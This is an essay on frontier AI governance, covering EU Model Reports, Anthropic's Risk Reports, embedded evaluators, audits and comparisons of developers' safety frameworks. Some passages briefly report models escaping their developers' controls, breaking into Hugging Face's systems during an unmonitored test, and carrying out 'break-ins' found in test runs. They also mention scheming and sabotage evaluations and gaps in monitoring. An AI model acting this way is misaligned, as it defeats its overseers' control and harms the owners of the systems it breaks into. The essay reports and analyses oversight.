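The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead and any discoveries that affect risk more widely, but not the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the regulator receives most of the evidence for its safety.

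The developer may redact the regulator's copy only where national security laws require it. The developer must send any updated report, with a changelog, within five business days of confirming it. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

Developers must also keep more information than they send to the AI Office, which can request any of it. For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, they must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and any products they know are built on it. If a model goes on the market in April 2027, its documentation must be kept until at least April 2037, though the model may be obsolete by 2029 and most of the people who assessed it may have left by 2037. Developers must also record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but the Code does not clearly apply the ten-year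 period to those records.

The public receives much less, because a signatory publishes only a summary of its Model Report, as with its framework, and only where this is necessary under the Code. The signatory can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it can omit the sample transcripts, the conditions that would reopen the decision and the plans for the next six months.

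### Model Reports, system cards and Risk Reports

Most of what the public knows about particular models comes from system cards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models together.

| | Model Report | System card | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Usually one model | Usually one model | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports |
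| Appears | By release, with later updates | At launch | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | The public; staff and outside reviewers may see more |
| Omissions | Only what national security law requires | Largely the developer's choice | Legal, commercial, safety and privacy redactions, each disclosed |
| Case for accepting the risk | Required | Varies | Required, including whether the benefits justify the risk |

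A Risk Report covers the whole company, so it can deal with problems that do not belong to any one launch. Anthropic's policy requires the report to cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and to state where its practice departed from the previous Risk Report. In August, Anthropic therefore admitted that its biological-weapons filters had not covered contractors, an error it would have had little reason to revisit in a system card for a new model. The Next Web judged this error more serious than the higher misalignment rating that most coverage had led with.

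Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and in August it used all 30 days. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

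The August report was also 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Few readers will closely check a document that long, which is another reason to pay specialists to do it.

Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. The contents page of its February report, for example, shows that it withheld a whole appendix. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic argues that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but fewer employees can now notice if a redaction makes the public version misleading.

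Governments outside the EU may also have to rely on what a company volunteers. In a follow-up letter about the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the office of US Congress member Casar complained that the company had not fully answered earlier questions (Casar's office, 2026). The office still wanted to know which period and models Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs had covered, and what the models' reasoning showed. The European Commission could compel answers if the AI Act applies to the tests.

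### Reviewing the framework itself

A Model Report may follow the framework exactly and still be wrong because the framework is out of date. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a framework review at least every 12 months, which should catch this.

The developer assesses adequacy and adherence separately. To assess adequacy, it also considers how it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records any lapses. If more are likely, it must write a plan to prevent them.

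Checking only whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework would not have revealed that the framework was out of date, because a company can follow an outdated framework perfectly.

The developer carries out the assessment itself. It must send the AI Office each new version of the framework, but Measure 1.4 does not require it to send the assessment. Unless the AI Office asks for the assessment, it may therefore see how a framework has changed without seeing the list of lapses.

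### When outsiders must test a model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. A developer can also proceed without external evaluators if it starts early and searches properly, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but finds no qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

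The exception for failed searches could matter a great deal because few organisations have everything an evaluator needs: expertise in both the risk and the testing of models, good information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Several developers may also want the same evaluator at the same time.

Outside evaluators should receive the same kinds of access, time and other resources as the developer's own testers, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also receive the model's chain of thought, records of its internal activity, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without express permission.

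OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 evaluation in which the group tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with other OpenAI models.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI could decide which findings were relevant. The Code is stricter, because the Model Report must include the evaluators' available reports, and they keep control over publishing their findings, within the limits of confidentiality.

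### How evaluators lose their independence

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer does not control. An evaluator can meet this definition and still be under pressure. The developer usually chooses who tests the model, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The developer may also limit the work to topics where it expects good results, or delay an unwelcome report until after the launch.

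Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports address some of these problems. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have a family, romantic or household relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also avoids reviewers whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with AI companies, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The rules contain nothing about future jobs at Anthropic, though the prospect of one could influence a reviewer as much as an existing investment.

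Lack of information can also compromise an honest review. For its review of the February chapter on automated AI research, METR received five passages that the public could not see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This is generous access for reviewing a document, but a reviewer who depends on the company's answers may never learn about a problem the company has missed.

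Outsiders can also check whether redactions hide anything important. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. It stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted, so readers can infer that the missing text would probably not change the result. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the Code.

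#### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi, although METR reviewed one chapter. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If its next Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, Anthropic will need a full outside review unless it publishes nearly all the important information.

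Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, usually after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. Reviewers can therefore influence the next decision more easily than the one described in the report. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but has not promised this.

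Even a late review can lead to corrections. On 8 May, more than two months after the February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and explained how the two differed. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders a more permanent place inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside a bank instead of visiting once a year. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

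| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Assessors' right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each publishes independently |
| Company's rights | May require narrow redactions | May redact confidential information and request delays |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not covered by these agreements |

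Employee-like access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving several organisations with different skills, so one may notice what another has missed.

OpenAI's right to request delays is the weaker point of its arrangement. The assessor can refuse, but it has a reason to agree because it depends on the company for continued access, and a finding published a month after a launch comes too late to stop the launch. Anthropic's comparison with banks also has limits. A bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot make the examiner leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

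METR reported in October that an outside test had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. It is encouraging that OpenAI allowed the test and that METR could publish the result. But METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports and tests Anthropic's models before release. A mistake or conflict of interest at METR could therefore affect much of the outside evidence about both developers.

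### Checking the procedure or the judgement

An outsider can check whether a developer did what it promised, or whether its conclusion about the risk is right. Anthropic commissions a review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer can check, for example, whether the company published a Risk Report on time, disclosed its redactions and gave the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's policy explicitly excludes substantive outcomes from this review, so a perfect result would be no evidence that the company was right to rate a risk "low".

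METR examined the judgement itself when it criticised the February chapter on automated AI research. A reviewer who checked only procedures could have found the chapter complete and on time. Reviewing judgements takes more expertise, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Procedural checks are still useful, because a judgement is unreliable if it depends on a test that the company skipped or a safeguard that it never switched on.

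*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes combining both. It defines an audit as rigorously verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. METR's ten-day test of Claude Mythos 5.1 was closer to the bottom of this scale, though its employee-like access could support an audit closer to the top. The paper, published in January, found that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

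#### Audits required by law

How much Illinois's yearly audits reveal from 2028 will depend on the standard the auditors apply. Each company writes its own framework, so the easiest audit would check whether the company followed it. That would uncover broken commitments without testing whether the commitments were strong enough.

California nearly had a similar rule. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that, without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly extreme cases. That worry is fair, since prosecutors would have to depend on whistleblowers, incidents and whatever the company published.

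California has since taken steps towards more outside checks. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems and models, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Before the signing, a California Assembly analysis of SB 813 distinguished audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Such assessments could come closer to checking the judgement, if the standard is demanding enough.

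*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own protections but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as an early choice with lasting effects. Detail matters for verification because an auditor can do little with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

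The Carnegie report also shows how small this field is. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. These ties don't make the recommendations wrong, but a state that wants independent auditors will have to find or train more people.

In November 2026, White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reported that the Australian government intended to require third-party evaluation of models and continuing disclosures about frameworks, under a new regulator.

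#### The developers' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

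According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the proposed body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. A Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that the working group was still debating whether the body should also test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared the standards would become a barrier to competitors.

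Common standards would help because each company now chooses its own tests and auditors have no agreed way to compare the results. The plan's weakness is enforcement, since nobody has set out what powers the new body would have. The three companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA operates under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. Stan reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

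Its independence is also uncertain. 李 lists METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, among the candidates for scientific adviser, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Her expertise would be valuable, but she would be advising a body founded by three companies whose models METR assesses. Her advice would cover rules that might decide which auditors those companies can hire.

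## How the leading developers' frameworks compare

Developers still have wide freedom over how they write their frameworks. The table compares eight frameworks. Its entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe the versions METR surveyed in December 2025, and some are probably out of date. Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

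| Developer | Document | Risks covered | Form of the thresholds | Development and internal use | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage by a model | Described capabilities | Risk Reports include the riskiest internal models | Voluntary; a separate framework serves for California's law |
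| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Described capabilities, High and Critical | Security controls at High, full safeguards at Critical | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The Code's four compulsory risks | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Internal use "in some cases" | Serves for California's law and the Code |
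| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber attacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | Described capabilities | Includes internal use | Signed the Code |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025 version) | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | How far a model uniquely enables a threat scenario | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk | California's law; did not sign the Code |
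| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025 version) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyber attacks; loss of control | Numerical limits on benchmarks | No conditions for halting development | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; advanced autonomy | Four described levels, low to critical | Conditions for halting development | Signed the Code |
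| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; automated AI research | Described capabilities | No conditions for halting development | Signed the Code |
| Mistral | No full public framework | – | – | – | Signed the Code |

As a signatory, Mistral must send the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen.

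### Revisions in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, saying it needed a broader approach that brought monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The rewrite appears to be unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November, although these include an updated specification of how its models should behave, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force.

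OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring and isolation in the summer, but its framework does not include them. The company could therefore drop these controls without breaking or amending the framework.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in April. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use, though METR had already recorded manipulation and misalignment in the September 2025 version. The institute also lists Google DeepMind among the developers that have weakened their promises to pause. It is unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

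None of the three Chinese developers in the institute's index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) has published a framework. Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about how often its models misbehave, and Z.ai discloses some procedures for incidents and for threats from internal use. Chinese developers are also subject to national laws, local regulations and technical standards. But a customer or a foreign government cannot look up what test result would make one of them hold back a model.

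### Which risks get attention

Of the 12 frameworks that METR surveyed, 11 covered biological and chemical weapons, at least 10 covered cyber attacks, and 6 covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's covered manipulation. Google DeepMind's was also the only one that had an entry for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, if its category of misaligned models counts as loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework now covers all four too.

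A developer can list a risk and still do little about it. OpenAI's governance framework names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against chemical and biological harm. It argues that the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are hard to get, and that nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. These priorities are sensible, but the list of risks alone does not show them.

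OpenAI also describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, apart from the part on AI self-improvement. That gap is more serious, because in the escapes of summer 2026 models got round their developers' controls. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with most companies describing research they hoped to do instead of protections they would apply.

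### Rules, numbers and judgement

If tests show that a new model can help novices make a known pathogen and that its filters miss 3% of dangerous requests, the required next steps depend on the design of the developer's framework.

A framework of fixed rules requires action on the first result over a threshold. Under Amazon's framework, for example, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards if evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. An outsider who hears that this has happened knows that Amazon must act, although "appropriate" leaves open how much it must do.

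A developer that uses numerical limits would look at the second result. With a limit of 5%, the model passes, and anyone with the same benchmark can repeat the check. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller American developer, relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers did. However, a developer can train its model to do well on a fixed set of questions, and attackers can ask different ones. A limit also has little effect unless the developer must act on it. xAI's 2025 framework described thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release.

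At OpenAI, a group of specialists would consider both results together. OpenAI calls its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Microsoft also preferred described levels to numbers, because descriptions give it flexibility while the science is still developing. Using judgement lets a developer account for badly run tests and unforeseen evidence. It allowed OpenAI to place Astra at the Critical level even though a literal reading of the threshold might not have required it.

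The same flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to predict a decision or show that it was wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. Under the framework, a committee could therefore approve a safeguard that it considers 60% likely to work or insist on 99%.

Judgement also depends on who exercises it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's view decisive, but outsiders would still not know what standard it applies.

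### Anthropic's move from rules to goals

Anthropic used fixed rules until February 2026. Under version 2.2 of its policy, crossing a threshold required the company to put a set list of safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, many with dates. Anthropic judges its own progress and can revise the goals.

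The old rules and the Roadmap differ when a model crosses a threshold before the required protections are ready. Suppose that in March 2027 a model crosses a threshold for which Anthropic needs much stronger security, and that the company finishes the work on 1 July, as its Roadmap plans. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model for about four months, unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. Under the Roadmap, it would have met its goal on time, and nothing in the Roadmap would have stopped it from using the model before July. Whether it had to wait would depend on its other promises, mainly on whether it had a clear lead over its competitors.

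#### What Anthropic gained

Goals can cover useful work that no threshold would trigger, such as better records of AI development. They also let a company aim for something it might not achieve. Anthropic, for example, set a goal of outperforming its bug bounties with automated red-teaming, and met it early. A company would be reluctant to make such a result a condition of releasing its next model, because nobody could be sure beforehand that it was possible.

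Anthropic's old rules were also less rigid than they looked. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, the company excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet.

#### What it lost

A missed goal has no automatic consequence. When Anthropic delayed a security project by four and a half months in May 2026, it only had to record the change. If the project had been a required safeguard, the delay could have held up a model.

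Goals also vary in how much meeting them achieves. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them. It had launched several "moonshot" research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals required the company to start or study something, and meeting them did not by itself make a model safer. Anthropic then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which was an improvement. The red-teaming goal was better from the start because it specified a result and what to compare it with.

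The Roadmap would work well alongside fixed rules. Anthropic dropped the rules because its rivals might not follow them, but that does not show that goals are a good substitute. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### Three outside assessments

METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute have each compared the frameworks, using different methods.

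#### METR's survey

METR checked 12 policies for nine common elements and quoted the relevant passages, but did not score the policies. All 12 had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven had measures to protect model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and a schedule for evaluations. Seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which was the least common element.

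The survey is a good guide to what developers write about, but it does not distinguish firm promises from vague ones. It includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which are no longer in force.

#### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues measured how much each framework commits its developer to do. They weighted their 65 criteria and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

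They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. Suppose there are only two criteria, with equal weight. One company scores 60% and 20%, and another scores 20% and 60%. Each averages 40%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would score 60%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
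| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because developers can borrow from other industries. Banks have risk officers and internal auditors, whereas nobody has a mature method for estimating the risk of a misaligned model. But most developers have borrowed little. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like that of a chief risk officer in detail. Governance changes like these are probably the easiest improvements to make, since they need no scientific progress.

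The study dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced their frameworks, and Meta and xAI probably have too. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, updated its ratings in July 2026.

#### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's index covers the companies' safety practices as a whole. Its summer 2026 edition groups 37 indicators into six areas, and only four of the indicators concern frameworks. The institute gathered public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six results.

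| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks, but each received a D-, largely because reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. This is only slightly worse than the grade for xAI, which has a framework. The grades therefore do not measure the documents alone.

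Anthropic's B- applies to version 3.3 or earlier, because version 3.4 came out in July, after the grading. All the grades also predate that summer's break-ins, Astra's release and Anthropic's August Risk Report.

The index and the SaferAI study both rate Anthropic's framework the strongest, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For the index's four framework indicators, the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation. A company could manage its risks well and still score badly on two of the index's indicators, which track whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

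### What the scores measure

A score for a framework mainly measures what a company has written down. Suppose a study checks frameworks for 50 equally weighted practices. A company that promises 40 of them but carries out only 10 scores 80%. Another that promises 15 and carries out all of them scores 30%, even though it carries out more practices than the first.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not reflect what it does, and that their study assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The Future of Life Institute includes evidence of what companies do, such as test results and reported incidents, but it generally has to assume that their official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

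OpenAI got the highest grade for risk assessment in the summer index because it ran a broad set of evaluations and used outside testers, but none of the six indicators in this area covered whether a company could contain a model while testing it. Within six weeks of the index's cut-off for evidence, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test that the company was not monitoring. The grade may still have been right, since OpenAI did run more kinds of test than its rivals.

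Scores can also understate a company's practice. OpenAI's expanded monitoring would not raise the score of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A company that writes cautiously because a court might enforce what it writes may also score lower than one that makes generous promises it can later withdraw.

The scores are still useful for showing what a company has committed to. If a framework has no process for finding unknown risks, outsiders have no promise to hold the company to, even if its staff look for such risks in private. Developers can also use low scores to identify practices that their competitors have already found workable. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own methods than to holding them to account.

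### Whether companies have kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Twenty companies have joined the Seoul commitments, four of them after the summit. In December 2025, ten months after the original signatories' deadline for publishing, METR found frameworks from only twelve companies. At least eight signatories therefore had no framework that METR counted.

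Evidence about other promises comes largely from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four lapses:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without first updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
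- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It argued that the three-day delay had allowed better testing and that the replacement tests were stronger. These explanations are plausible, and a company that reports a three-day delay is probably not hiding much longer ones. The third lapse was the most serious, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

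In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous passage, and changed the policy's treatment of the buffer. For elicitation, it changed its own practice instead, by tracking the gaps systematically. In early 2026, it also expanded the channels through which staff can report possible violations and let them ask about one informally, which may reveal more lapses.

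OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best test so far of its framework. The company kept its most important promise by declaring that the model had reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives 3 September as the release date, two days after the company published that finding. The decision was not necessarily rushed, since OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, but outsiders had almost no time to examine the evidence before the public could use the model.

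#### Promises that companies withdraw

Counting breaches makes companies that withdraw commitments early look better than they should, because they can no longer breach those commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a retreat without a record of what changed and why.

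The companies reply that a pause works only if others join it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute objects that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and that no company has offered to stop first. In April, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The delays by OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 went further than these offers because neither company waited for other companies to join.

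Court cases under California's law could produce firmer evidence of whether developers keep their promises, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.
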